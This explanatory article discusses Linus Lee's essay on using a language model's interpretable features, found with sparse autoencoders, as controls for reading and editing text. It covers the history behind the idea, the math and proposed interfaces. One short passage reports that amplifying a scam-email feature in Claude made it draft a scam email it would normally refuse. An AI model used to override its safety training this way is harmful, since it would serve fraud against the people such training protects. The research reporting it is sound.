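# Linus Lee's "Synthesizer for thought": a language model's internal features as controls for reading and writing

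## What does "Synthesizer for thought" argue?

*Synthesizer for thought* is an essay by the software researcher Linus Lee, published on 23 June 2024. Lee starts with the history of music. Once people understood sound mathematically, they could build electronic instruments that assemble a sound from separate parts and let a player adjust each one. He argues that research on language models is making something similar possible for writing. Software could list the concepts and stylistic traits in a sentence as adjustable quantities, let a person raise or lower each one, and convert the result back into words.

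Lee spent 2022 on independent research into tools for reading and writing, and in January 2023 he joined Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. He left in August 2024 for the investment firm Thrive Capital, as Lee (2024) announced in *Joining Thrive Capital*. By 2026 he was its head of AI, according to his AI Council speaker page, *Linus Lee*.

### The basic terms

Lee uses the example sentence "A synthesizer produces music very differently than an acoustic instrument." A language model computes with numbers, so it first converts the sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. In one of the models Lee used, the list has 1,024 entries. If those entries serve as coordinates, every sentence is a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, called the model's latent space or embedding space. Texts that the model treats as similar are close together in this space. A sentence comparing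 an organ with a piano would presumably be near Lee's example, and a soup recipe far from it.

A reader can learn almost nothing from any one of the 1,024 numbers. A feature is a direction in the space that stands for something people can name, such as a topic, a tone or a grammatical form. For the synthesizer sentence, Lee's software lists features including "Technical electronics and signal processing" and "Comparison between entities". Each feature has an activation, which measures how strongly it is present in the text. Listing the active features with their activations is called decomposition.

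Steering means changing the output by raising or lowering a feature inside the model, whereas prompting means telling the model in ordinary language what to do. Lee raised the "Discussions about parenthood" feature in the sentence and got "A parent often produces music differently from their children." The new sentence still compares ways of producing music, but it no longer mentions the synthesizer or the acoustic instrument.

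The search for features is part of mechanistic interpretability, research that examines a neural network's internal parts to try to explain what it computes. In *Prism*, the technical report he published the day before the essay, Lee (2024) compares this to working out what a program does without its source code. Features correspond to the program's variables, and activations to their values.

### The complaint about prompts

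Lee was dissatisfied with chat before ChatGPT came out. In *Imagining better interfaces to language models* (1 May 2022), he observed that the first software for any new capability tends to expose the underlying machinery. Early desktop systems made people handle files and folders, while later photo apps let them browse pictures without thinking about files. Text completion seemed to him to be at a similar early stage, with the chat window as a thin wrapper around it. Chat also keeps track of information badly. Someone booking a trip on a website can see the outbound flight while choosing the return, but in a conversation they have to remember it or ask again.

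His other complaint was that a prompt gives the user only one control. The user writes it, waits, reads the result and tries again. Computing had already moved from typed commands to touch screens, and Lee wanted the same change for text. He wanted to drag a handle on an essay to make it less formal, or drag one sentence onto another and see which sentences lie between them. Interface designers call this direct manipulation, in which people see the objects they work on and change them with quick, reversible actions.

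Four days later, in *Thoughts at the boundary between machine and mind* (2022), Lee added a safety argument. A user cannot smoothly adjust a text prompt, for example to make the answer slightly more specific; someone skilled has to rewrite it. Lee thought this was a risk as well as a nuisance, because people were also using prompts for alignment, the task of making AI systems act in keeping with human values and goals. As evidence, he cited Gopher, a Google language model whose developers opened conversations with a prompt of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The prompt consisted mostly of instructions to be truthful, respectful and unbiased. Lee reasoned that if people convey their values to machines through so coarse a channel, designing better channels is part of the alignment problem. He was blunter in a short online note, part of which he quoted in that post: "Chat isn't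 it. Prompt engineering isn't it."

The Gopher prompt shows developers relying on written instructions for good behavior, but it is not evidence that finer controls would make a model safer, and Lee offered no case in which they had. In the 2024 essay, Lee makes no safety argument and recommends the new controls only for what they might do for reading, writing and thinking.

By mid-2022 Lee had prototypes that could group embeddings and find intermediate points between them, but he could not tell what any embedding represented, or what it meant that one had a 0.8 where another had a 0.3. This stalled his work for a long time. Lee later wrote that without an answer, embedding spaces were "glorified ranking algorithms". He also changed his mind about the solution. In May 2022 he doubted that even a fully understood language model would give people the feeling of guiding text by hand, but by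 2024 he thought nobody could build good interfaces of this kind until people understood the models better.

### An earlier version of the idea

Lee credits Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017) as his precedent. They proposed that people should work directly with the representations inside machine learning models, and demonstrated this with a tool they built for type designers. In a January 2023 note, Lee wrote that no other work better captured the potential he felt in AI for augmenting human intelligence, and he borrows from it again in *Prism*.

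Their model had learned from more than 50,000 fonts to describe a letter with 40 numbers, where an image of 64 by 64 pixels needs 4,096. To make a bolding control, the user picks some bold fonts and some ordinary ones. The tool averages the 40 numbers over each group and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction in latent space, and bolding a new font means adding some of it:

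new font = old font + amount × (average of bold fonts − average of ordinary fonts)

This works better than thickening every stroke. In a capital A, for instance, the tool lowers the crossbar, which keeps the enclosed space open and the letter legible. Type designers do this too, but the model learned the rule from examples, without anyone programming it. Carter and Nielsen extended the method to sentences, varying the length, sarcasm or tone of a line by Jane Austen.

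Carter and Nielsen contrasted this use of computers with what they called cognitive outsourcing, where a person asks a machine a question and takes the answer. In their view, a good tool gives its users new operations to think with, as experienced Photoshop users come to think in layers. Lee's essay rests on the same hope. Carter and Nielsen also acknowledged that in some face models, adding a smile made faces look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures. They doubted that vectors made by simple averaging would stay in use, but they expected the style of interface to last longer.

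### What Anthropic had just shown

Carter also co-wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the research that made features widely known. It was published on 21 May 2024, a month before Lee's essay, and reported features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that the researchers' employer, Anthropic, was then selling. The researchers built three dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that did.

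One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese and Russian text and in photographs. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2024) reports that when researchers amplified this feature and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The experiment showed that the feature affected the model's behavior rather than just accompanying mentions of the bridge, so it could be used as a control.

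Anthropic then put the altered model online for 24 hours. Asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. Anthropic stressed that it had neither added a hidden instruction nor retrained the model. When the programmer Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison, 2024, *Golden Gate Claude*). The demonstration was vivid but crude, because a single feature turned up that far crowded out whatever the user had asked about.

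Another Anthropic experiment complicates Lee's 2022 argument. When the researchers strongly activated a feature that responds to scam emails, the model drafted a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. Fine control can therefore override safety training as well as support it. Anthropic did not offer this control to users.

Lee did most of the work behind *Prism* between December 2023 and February 2024, while Anthropic's was under way, so he was not simply reacting to it. He published *Prism* once the larger results were out.

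### The argument, step by step

Lee's essay proceeds by analogy, in roughly these steps.

1. People came to understand sound as a combination of overlapping waves, which mathematics describes exactly. Architects could then engineer the acoustics of a concert hall, and musicians could talk precisely about tuning.
2. Engineers built devices that work in both directions. Some record a sound and split it into component waves; others, such as oscillators and speakers, turn a mathematical description into something people can hear.
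3. A synthesizer makes sound electronically, so designers can attach any control to it: a keyboard, a touchscreen, a drum machine, a piece of software. The way a violin makes sound largely fixes how a player must hold and bow it. A synthesizer has no such constraint.
4. Musicians made sounds that no natural material could produce and shared them as digital files. Electronic pop and techno followed.
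5. Color went the same way. Mathematical models of how people perceive it gave photographers filters and color curves, and a vocabulary of hue, saturation and contrast. Lee concludes that a breakthrough in the mathematics of a medium brings new tools, and that new creative forms come with them.
6. Language models now supply such a mathematics for ideas. An idea is a combination of features in a space of numbers, and software can take a text apart into features and rebuild a text from them.
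7. New instruments for thought should therefore follow. Lee does not name one. The essay closes on an unfinished sentence, "The instrument that results…?"

The first five steps are history, and the main doubt about them is that two media are weak support for a general rule. Lee does not look for a counterexample, a case where people worked out the mathematics of a medium but little new art followed.

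Step 6 is far more open to dispute. In draft notes for the essay, Lee called decomposition into features "quite analogous" to the Fourier transform, the mathematical operation that splits a sound into pure waves. Both express something complicated as a weighted sum of simpler parts. But a Fourier transform loses no information and uses the same family of waves for every sound, whereas researchers have to learn a dictionary of features from one particular model, and it only approximates that model's internal numbers. The features Templeton and colleagues found explained at least 65% of the variation in Claude 3 Sonnet's numbers, so they gave a partial account of how that model represents text. Lee claims much more than that when he writes, "We understood the physics of ideas".

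Carter and Nielsen had already raised a difficulty with step 7. Synthesizers mattered to music because they could produce sounds outside the existing range. Some generative models, if trained perfectly, would only reproduce the range of their training examples. A control panel for such a model might be excellent for everyday craft but useless for inventing the equivalent of techno. Carter and Nielsen tentatively suggested that imperfect models might be more interesting to artists, that designers could add operations that deliberately go beyond what the model has learned, and that a powerful enough model might contain ideas no person had yet had. Lee does not address the problem in the essay.

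### What Lee had built and what he imagined

Two techniques in the essay had already worked in Prism: breaking a sentence into features, and editing it by changing one of them. Lee also had a prototype that highlights where a chosen feature is active in a text, which the essay uses to mark the passages about water in the opening of *Moby-Dick*. Lee presents the rest as proposals, including a display of themes down the edge of a page and a public library of writing styles. The draft notes call the piece "a kind of vision doc". Only the last section is unclear about what already exists, because it retells the history of the synthesizer with "ideas" in place of "sound" and stays in the past tense, as if the new instruments had already been built.

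Most of these proposals are hard to prove wrong because nobody has built the interfaces they describe. An exception is Lee's comparison of features with prompts. People already share prompts such as "Explain this to me like Richard Feynman", which he likens to filters for writing. He says working with features will be much more powerful, because "features can be combined together much more cleanly than textual instructions in prompts."

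Researchers can check that by requesting several changes to one text at once, first with written instructions and then by raising features, and counting how many of the changes appear and how much of the remaining text stays the same. The essay doesn't make this comparison. Its one worked edit adds a single feature, and that alone replaced both things the original sentence compared. In *Prism*, Lee stacks several features on one passage and reports that they combine predictably, but he doesn't compare the results with prompted ones, and he concedes that for general editing his method "isn't yet competitive with prompting larger models".

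## How can a sentence be taken apart and rebuilt from features?

Most embedding models turn a sentence into numbers but can't turn the numbers back into a sentence. Lee wanted to edit the numbers and read the result, so he built Contra, a model that converts in both directions, and released it in October 2023. Prism later added a dictionary of named features that a person can raise or lower between the two conversions.

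### From text to numbers and back

Contra has an encoder, which condenses up to 512 tokens into a single embedding, and a decoder, which writes text from that embedding alone. Lee adapted it from Google's T5 language model and trained it to restore passages of filtered English Wikipedia text with 30% of the tokens hidden. His model card, *Bottleneck T5*, lists four sizes, with embeddings of 512, 768, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers.

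Converting a sentence to an embedding and back loses detail. On the model card, a greeting that includes "My name is Linus" comes back as "I'm named after Linus". Willison (2023), in *Bottleneck T5 Text Autoencoder*, described the output as the original text "or a close imitation". The sample code also picks words partly at random, so one embedding can yield different sentences. When Lee edits a sentence, some of the differences between input and output may therefore come from Contra rather than the edit.

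Lee first found directions much as Carter and Nielsen had, by averaging the embeddings of examples. In a conference talk, *The Hidden Life of Embeddings*, Lee (2023) moved the embedding of a description of a science fiction novel along a "shorter" direction. This gave briefer descriptions of roughly the same content, and moving it further shortened them again. But with this method, someone has to think of each quality in advance and collect examples of it. Lee mentioned in the talk that Anthropic and others had begun to find directions automatically, and two months later he started applying their method to Contra.

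### Why features overlap

In 1,024 dimensions, at most 1,024 directions can be at right angles to one another, but a good language model has to represent many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models do this by letting features share directions to some extent, which causes little confusion if the features rarely occur together. Lee's example is a model that gives "talks about cooking" and "memory allocation in C++" nearby directions. Hardly any sentence is about both.

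Any one sentence uses only a few of the thousands of available features, a property called sparsity. Sparsity also makes it possible to separate the features again, because a second network can look for a short list of features that accounts for each embedding.

### Learning the dictionary

Lee took Minipile, a medium-sized collection of English text, and split it into about 31 million sentences. Contra converted each sentence into an embedding. On these embeddings he trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an embedding as a list of activations and then tries to rebuild the embedding from the list:

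f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = average over all sentences of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁ ]

The symbols have the following meanings, with sizes for the dictionary that Lee recommends, lg-v6.

- x is the embedding of one sentence, a list of 1,024 numbers, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it.
- f is the list of activations, one for each of about 8,000 features.
- W_e, the encoder weights, is a table of numbers that measures how far x points toward each feature.
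- W_d, the decoder weights, is the table used for the return trip. Each column is the direction of one feature in latent space.
- b_d and b_e are fixed offsets that the SAE learns. The first acts as a common starting point for all embeddings, and the second sets how much evidence a feature needs before it activates.
- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some positive degree.
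- ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.
- ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the activations, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts.

An SAE could reduce its error by using many features for every sentence, but the λ term penalizes this. If λ is too high early in training, many features permanently stop activating. Lee avoided this by raising λ gradually over the first quarter of training.

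Lee tried dictionaries 8, 16, 32 and 64 times the size of the embedding, and only the smallest gave good results. He believed the larger ones needed settings he had no time to find. Even in lg-v6, many features almost never activated and seemed to mean little. The interpretable features were fewer and activated more often.

Lee went through his 31 million sentences twice, whereas published work on SAEs had used tens of billions of samples. He expected more data to change some numbers but not the core results. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on language models using between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was often close to its final quality after a small part of the data, but the features took much longer to become stable. In one model, 2% of the features found with 5 million tokens closely matched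 a feature found with 500 million, as did 29% of those found with 50 million. These percentages do not carry over to Prism, because those SAEs read tokens and not whole sentences, but Lee could likewise have had enough data for good reconstructions and too little for the features to become stable.

### Naming the features

An SAE produces numbered features without names. To label each one, Lee showed GPT-4 the 50 sentences that activated it most strongly and others that did not activate it, and asked what only the activating sentences had in common. Some labels are topics, such as "Railway and Train References". Others describe wording or grammar, such as starting with the letter L or following the pattern "not…, but…".

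GPT-4 tended to propose labels that were too general, such as "Coherent, factual English sentences". To filter these out, Lee had it estimate how many sentences in each group fit the label, and subtracted:

score = share of activating sentences that fit − share of non-activating sentences that fit

Suppose the label "Sweet Treats and Baking" fits 92% of the activating sentences and 2% of the others. Its score is 0.92 − 0.02 = 0.90. "Coherent, factual English sentences" might fit 98% of the activating sentences and 95% of the others, for a score of 0.03. Lee treated labels above 0.8 as confident.

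A high score shows that a label separates the strongest examples from sentences where the feature is absent. It doesn't measure how well the label fits weaker activations, and Lee acknowledged that a feature could have a second meaning that his labels miss. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found such a feature in a dictionary of 4,096 features for a Google embedding model. It responds to both mathematical transforms and questions about the Transformers robots, so a writer who raised a control labeled "transforms" might get text about the robots.

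A convincing label also doesn't prove that the model has learned the concept. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic labels for those features could still score highly on a similar test. But Lee had better evidence than his scores, because when he changed a feature, the text often changed in the way you would expect from its label.

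### Three ways to change a feature

In his main example, Lee applies the feature "Nautical terms and situations" to a two-sentence description of his own research and compares three methods.

| Version | Opening of the first sentence | End of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "This research investigates the future of knowledge representation" | "clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers" |
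| Addition | "Her research investigates the development of shipboard knowledge" | "navigate faster and more dreamily" |
| SAE intervention | "This research venture investigates the representation of human knowledge" | "more proficient and more brilliant navigators" |
| Feature gradients | "This research lab investigates the development of maritime exploration" | "better thinkers and more prolific swimmers" |

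Addition moves the embedding along the feature's direction and decodes the result. It makes strong edits, but overlapping features interfere with one another. In Lee's example, the features "Mentions of the US government" and "Discussion of economics" point in partly similar directions because the two subjects often come up together.

A two-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Let the government feature point along (1, 0) and the economics feature along (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. Adding 2 units of the government feature moves the embedding by (2, 0). The projection of that move onto the economics direction is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2, so the edit also moves the embedding 1.2 units toward economics, even though it was meant to change only the government feature.

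In Contra, strengthening one feature also weakens everything else, because the decoder rescales every embedding to length 1. If a feature's direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the original embedding, adding 2 units of it leaves the original with about 45% of its former weight (1 divided by the square root of 5). This may be one reason strong edits lose so much of the source text.

SAE intervention converts the embedding into activations, sets the chosen feature to a new value and converts the list back. It then adds the residual, the part of the embedding that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lee expected cleaner edits, because the SAE has learned to undo some of the interference. His formulas do not support this. The conversion back is a weighted sum, so everything except the changed feature cancels out:

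edited embedding = x + (new activation − old activation) × feature direction

That is addition with a different amount. In the toy case, raising the government feature by 2 still adds 1.2 toward economics. If the nautical feature was at zero in the original passage, as seems likely, the two methods give the same embedding at the same setting. The sentences in Lee's example would then differ because of a difference in strength, a detail of the software that he did not describe, or chance in the decoding.

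Lee's feature gradients method addresses interference between features. It starts with the embedding produced by addition and adjusts it in up to 500 small steps. Each step brings the activations the SAE computes from the embedding closer to those the user wants. In the toy case, if projections stand in for activations, the ideal move is (2, −1.5). It still goes 2 units toward government, and its projection on economics is 2 × 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.8 = 0. With thousands of overlapping features, there may be no exact solution, so the method only makes the total error small.

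Lee's published code does not quite match this description. It steers the embedding toward a list named `original_features`. If the list holds the activations of the unedited sentence, as its name and one comment in the code suggest, the procedure gradually undoes the edit. Another comment describes the target as "our desired feature dictionary", which fits Lee's explanation. The nautical theme survives in his result, so some other part of the program probably puts the new value into the list first. Anyone who reuses the function has to put the new value into the list themselves.

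Lee judged that feature gradients kept much of the original wording and structure. In the table, the feature gradient version keeps the phrase "thinkers and more prolific", but it omits the software mentioned in Lee's passage, which the SAE intervention version keeps. After hundreds of edits, he found addition better for broad qualities such as topic or voice, and feature gradients better for narrow ones such as a particular word or number. He had not studied this rigorously, and he chose the published examples by hand, so they show that such edits can work but not how often.

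Some of them are still striking. Lee had trained the model mostly on English, but raising a single feature turned the passage into broken French. Combining features for history, baking and sailing produced a text about shipwrecks and cake decorations that ends with "the more sophisticated craft of sailing and vanilla". All three themes appear, but almost nothing remains of the original subject.

### How far the comparison with sound holds

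Lee's comparison with sound waves in *Synthesizer for thought* would be loose even if an SAE didn't have to learn its dictionary and reproduced the embedding exactly. A Fourier transform of a digital recording produces exactly as many independent numbers as the recording contains. The waves are at right angles to one another, in the same sense that directions in latent space can be, so an engineer can turn one down without changing the amount of any other.

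Lee's SAE has eight times as many features as dimensions, so many directions have to overlap. No control reaches the residual, so that part of the sentence passes through unchanged. Contra also has to generate a new sentence, which it sometimes gets wrong, whereas a loudspeaker only plays back the waves it receives.

A playable instrument doesn't need such exactness. Controls on real synthesizers also interact. Opening a filter, for example, makes a note brighter and often louder. Players cope because the interaction is the same every time they turn the knob. A finished SAE is just as consistent because its weights no longer change, but Contra chooses words at random, so its output can vary. It is harder to establish whether the features belong to the language model or only to one SAE's description of it.

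### Is there one true dictionary?

A Fourier transform always gives the same result for the same recording, but SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, varying only the random numbers from which training starts. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% had a close counterpart in a second run. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% did. Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings, so a single run probably misses concepts that another would find.

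The size of the dictionary matters too. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any size yields a list that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. When they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, some improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionaries had missed information.

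The larger dictionaries instead bundled several concepts into single features. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The penalty on activations encourages such bundles because it favors using fewer features at once. For three colors and three shapes, a small dictionary might learn six features and use two to describe a blue square. A large one can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one, but a writer would then have no separate control for "blue".

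Lee's design is less sensitive to random starts than the SAEs behind the headline figures. Paulo and Belrose got those figures from TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest activations. Lee used the older type, which penalizes the sum of activations, and Paulo and Belrose found it more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two types on GPT-2, with 16,384 features each and about the same number active at a time. In the older type, 81% of features reappeared in at least 95% of repeat runs, against 52% for TopK. But the older type explained only 83% of the variation in the model's numbers, compared with 89% for TopK.

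In their TopK SAEs, they also found that features that rarely reappear across runs contribute little to the reconstruction. Many respond to punctuation or fragments of words. These features differ between runs, but as a group they cover much the same region of latent space.

The best evidence for Lee comes from Peng and colleagues, because they studied text-embedding models, the kind he used. They argue that if a model builds its embeddings from a set of basic features, SAEs should recover the most common ones first and keep them as the dictionary grows. They give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". This lets the person use one word instead of two, but it doesn't work for describing a tree standing alone, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more useful across many situations.

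They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for two large embedding models. About 70% of the feature directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. This much agreement is hard to explain if features are accidents of training. It suggests that a control for a common topic would survive retraining, although a large minority of features would not.

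A dictionary can be useful without being unique, as Leask and colleagues say. They advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition". That is enough for a writer who wants to make a paragraph less formal and has a control that does it. People who want to exchange settings will have more trouble, because "feature 13188" means nothing to someone with a different dictionary. The lack of uniqueness is a serious problem for Lee's phrase "the physics of ideas", because the parts an SAE finds in an idea depend partly on the size of the dictionary and on the random numbers used to start its training.

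## What would the instruments look like, and how have designers taken up the idea?

In *Synthesizer for thought*, Lee combines decomposition and steering with displays that people already use for music, photographs and program code. Some of the designs only help a person read, while others also let them edit.

### Displays for reading

The simplest design is a heatmap, which needs only decomposition. The user picks a feature from a menu, and the software highlights the sentences where that feature is active. In Lee's *Moby-Dick* example, the feature is "Water-related and Natural Environment Context", and yellow marks the sentences about sailing, the ocean and Manhattan's waterfront.

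Lee wants to do this across thousands or millions of books and PDFs. A researcher could switch on "mention of geopolitical conflict" and "escalating rhetoric", look for bright patches and zoom in on them. An ordinary search would return a ranked list of a few dozen items and lose most of that detail. Lee also compares the heatmap to syntax highlighting, the coloring that helps programmers navigate code. He borrows an illustration from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had colored text by the activity of single cells in a neural network. One cell was active inside quotation marks and another inside "if" statements in C code. Karpathy used the colors to show what the network had learned, and Lee proposes using similar ones to navigate the text.

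A heatmap can be made without features, since someone who already knows what to look for could ask a language model to mark every passage about geopolitical conflict. Decomposition into features is more useful when the reader doesn't know what to look for, because it can list themes nobody asked about.

Lee's second reading display is modeled on the spectrogram, a picture of a sound that shows how strong each frequency is over time. Bass lines and melodies leave recognizable shapes in it, so it works as a thumbnail of a song. For text, Lee imagines a reader on a phone swiping in from the scrollbar to see a colored vertical strip. Each column tracks one feature, such as sentiment or narrative tension, from the start of the story to the end. Sliding a finger over a column brings up the feature's name and the part of the text that matches it best.

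This is harder to do for text than for sound. Frequencies run from low to high, so neighboring bands in a spectrogram belong together. Features have no such order, so someone has to choose a few columns and arrange them. Prism also learned its features from single sentences. That may be enough for sentiment, but tension depends on the preceding text, which can make "The door was open" dull or terrifying.

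### Displays for editing

Music software such as Logic Pro shows a song as a stack of tracks, often one for each instrument, and lets a producer adjust each track's volume over time. In Lee's version, each track is a feature or a group of features, and each measure is a sentence or a thought. A writer could raise the technical depth in the middle of an essay and lower it toward the end, or turn on a feature only for certain sentences. The software would use decomposition to draw the tracks and steering to make the changes.

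Turning up the bass doesn't change the drum track, but sentences depend on one another. One of Lee's nautical edits changed "This research" to "Her research". If a track view made that edit to one sentence without changing the others, "her" would refer to a woman mentioned nowhere else in the text. *Texterial* (Shen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing system, TaleBrush, that avoids this problem by generating new text instead of editing old text. The writer draws the arc of a story on a canvas, and a language model writes a narrative that follows the curve.

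Another of Lee's designs, the semantic diff, shows the results of an edit before the user makes it. (Programmers use "diff" for the differences between two versions.) Lee based the design on an interactive graph of predator and prey populations on the website Red Blob Games, where hovering over a control shows faint gray curves for other settings. In a writing tool, hovering over "Figurative language" might fan out alternative sentences like playing cards. The software would have to steer the passage to several strengths of that feature and generate a sentence for each.

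People can take in twenty curves at a glance, but they have to read sentences one by one. Lee foresees this and suggests a lighter version, which colors each word of the existing passage according to whether it would be more or less likely in more figurative writing. He doesn't say how to compute the color. One way would be to compare the model's probability for each word with and without steering:

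color value = log₂(probability with the feature raised ÷ probability without)

If raising the feature increased the probability of "devoured" from 1% to 4%, the word's value would be 2. If it lowered the probability of "approximately" from 10% to 5%, that word's value would be −1. The writer could then see which words to reconsider without reading any alternatives.

### Finding one feature among thousands

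Lee's mock-up of an editor has sliders for "Narrative", "Quotes" and "Technical", and a square pad that runs from literal to figurative in one direction and from casual to formal in the other. But Prism's dictionary has thousands of features, and Lee writes that people "struggle to navigate spaces more than 3-4 dimensions deep". He had no solution ready, and three weeks before the essay he wrote in his newsletter *Revival* (2024) that he planned to experiment with ways of presenting tens of thousands or even millions of features.

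Sparsity removes part of the difficulty, because only a few features are active in a given sentence and software can show just those. That doesn't help a writer who wants to add something new. To bring parenthood into the sentence about synthesizers, the writer would have to scroll through the dictionary or type the feature's name, and typing a name is close to writing a prompt.

Lee thinks a new notation might help. His example comes from Gytis Daujotas's *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*. Daujotas applies a feature to a nearly blank standard picture until the picture strongly expresses it, and uses the result as the feature's icon. One icon shows hands holding a glowing sphere, another an American robin. People can then compare features by their icons. Lee felt that browsing them was like inventing a new kind of word, perhaps for patterns that no existing word describes.

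An icon shows the effect of raising a feature, whereas a label in Prism is GPT-4's guess about what activates the feature. Icons can still be ambiguous. One that Lee reproduces shows three white spheres in a row, and the feature could be about spheres, whiteness, the number three or things in rows. It is also unclear what an icon for a writing style would look like. Lee leaves open whether such a notation should be pictorial or abstract.

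Lee also wants people to share what they find. Owners of the OP-1, a small synthesizer, exchange sounds through a website called op1.fun. Photographers trade filters, and cinematographers share files that reproduce a particular color style. Lee proposes a similar catalog of narrative voices, speaking tones and kinds of figurative language. Decomposition could extract a style from existing writing, and a user would browse the catalog, download a style and apply it to a draft through steering.

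OP-1 sounds are easy to share because all owners have the same instrument. Feature settings work only with one language model and one feature dictionary, so somebody would have to remake them whenever either changed. A prompt works on almost any model, though not identically. The library could instead store sample passages and let each user's software extract the style from them, but then two users might get different results from the same entry.

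### From a thought to a chart

In July 2024 Lee presented a design for a complete tool at a demo night in New York. His write-up, *A notebook for seeing with language models* (2024), describes a notebook that treats documents as collections of concepts instead of words. Lee says on the *Research* page of his website that the tool is hypothetical.

Lee, as the user, types that he wants to create a community of researchers interested in the future of computing, AI and interfaces. The notebook brings up related images, PDFs and notes from his own collection or the web. When he hovers over a document, the notebook highlights the part of his input that brought it up. He then opens a sidebar that lists every feature in his input, and hovering over a feature shows which documents share it.

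Next Lee selects two concepts, large industrial research bets and AI, and sees the documents that express both. A heatmap gives each concept its own color and might show that many papers on AI and automation go on to discuss industrial shifts. He can also save a useful combination under a new name, as he does when he joins three concepts about large-scale creative collaboration into "collective creative project ideas". The notebook then treats the group as a single concept and can chart the concept's prominence in his library over time.

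Lee doesn't say how the software should combine activations, and the choice affects how documents are ranked for the user. Suppose one document scores 0.9 for AI and 0 for research bets, while another scores 0.4 for each. Adding the scores ranks the first document higher, 0.9 to 0.8, although it has nothing to do with research bets. Taking the lower of each document's two scores ranks the second higher, 0.4 to 0.

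The notebook can also compare the new concept with others. While preparing the talk, Lee found that it was related to a concept about interviews with creative leaders such as film directors. He hadn't expected this, and he thinks tools for knowledge should surprise people more often. He says most AI tools rely on the user to ask a precise question. Some surprising links will arise by chance, though. A dictionary of 8,000 features contains about 32 million pairs, and if one unrelated pair in a thousand looked related by chance, users would face about 32,000 false leads. Lee treats his finding as a clue and examines it with a scatter plot. A user would still have to read the documents to know whether the link meant anything.

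The notebook never changes a text. Each step relies on decomposing it, so a developer could build the notebook without solving the problems Lee ran into when he tried to edit sentences.

### What Lee expects of a good tool

Lee's *What makes a good human interface?* (3 August 2024) sets two standards for tools that people use to explore a subject or a creative medium, rather than to finish a well-defined task. Such a tool should let people see information clearly from the right perspectives, and express what they want as naturally and precisely as they wish.

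Video editing software meets the first standard with timelines, audio waveforms and charts of the colors in a frame. For the second, Lee describes controls that stand in for things people can't grab directly, such as the color picker a design program puts beside a shape. Spreadsheets do something similar for the intermediate steps of a calculation. Lee finds almost nothing like this for the steps of thinking, and writes that "we still can't play with thoughts, only words." A feature slider would be a control of this kind.

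Five days later Lee added that great creative tools reward mastery and allow uses their makers never planned. A guitar does both. The video game Guitar Hero is easier to pick up, but it offers only one way of making music, however long someone practices. By that standard, a fixed row of sliders could fail even if people found them easy and pleasant to use. A large dictionary of features leaves more room for invention, because users can combine features in ways nobody had thought of.

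Lee has published less since then. By late July 2026, *Posts*, the index of his blog, listed three entries for 2025 and none for 2026. When he joined Thrive Capital, he wrote that he wanted to spend much more time on interpretability and interfaces. In *Handmade wonder* (2025), he described coding a small website by hand and changing the design as he went. He thought the result would have been very different if he had typed his first idea into ChatGPT. He believed powerful AI tools could allow equally close contact with the material, but only with "more sophisticated interfaces than natural language dialogue".

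His May 2026 talk for AI Council was about a different problem, how to find and select information for Thrive's AI assistant, Puck. The following month he gave a talk called "Notational Intelligence", which is also the title of his 2022 essay on notation. His home page lists both talks and still includes interpretability and interfaces in its description of his current work, so his new job isn't evidence that he has given up the idea.

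### Designers with a link to Lee

Very few published works mention the essay by name, though others are less directly connected to it. The only outside page known to name it is the reference list for an August 2025 episode of the podcast *Dialectic*, on which Lee was the guest.

The technologist Matt Webb published a post about the future of interacting with text on 31 May 2024, three weeks before Lee's essay. Two days later, in *Revival*, Lee wrote that the post captured "so much of what I've been working toward" over the previous three years. He also linked to his own sketches, already titled "A synthesizer for thought", of how to build the interfaces Webb had discussed.

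tinymorph, a student's capstone project for a writing tool, does credit Lee. The acknowledgments thank "Linus for his general exploration in machine-native interfaces", along with several interpretability researchers, but don't name the essay. The project plans visual interfaces that let people explore ideas in any order as they write. Its case against chat closely resembles Lee's from May 2022, down to the "thin wrapper" and the example of planning a trip.

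### Similar ideas from elsewhere

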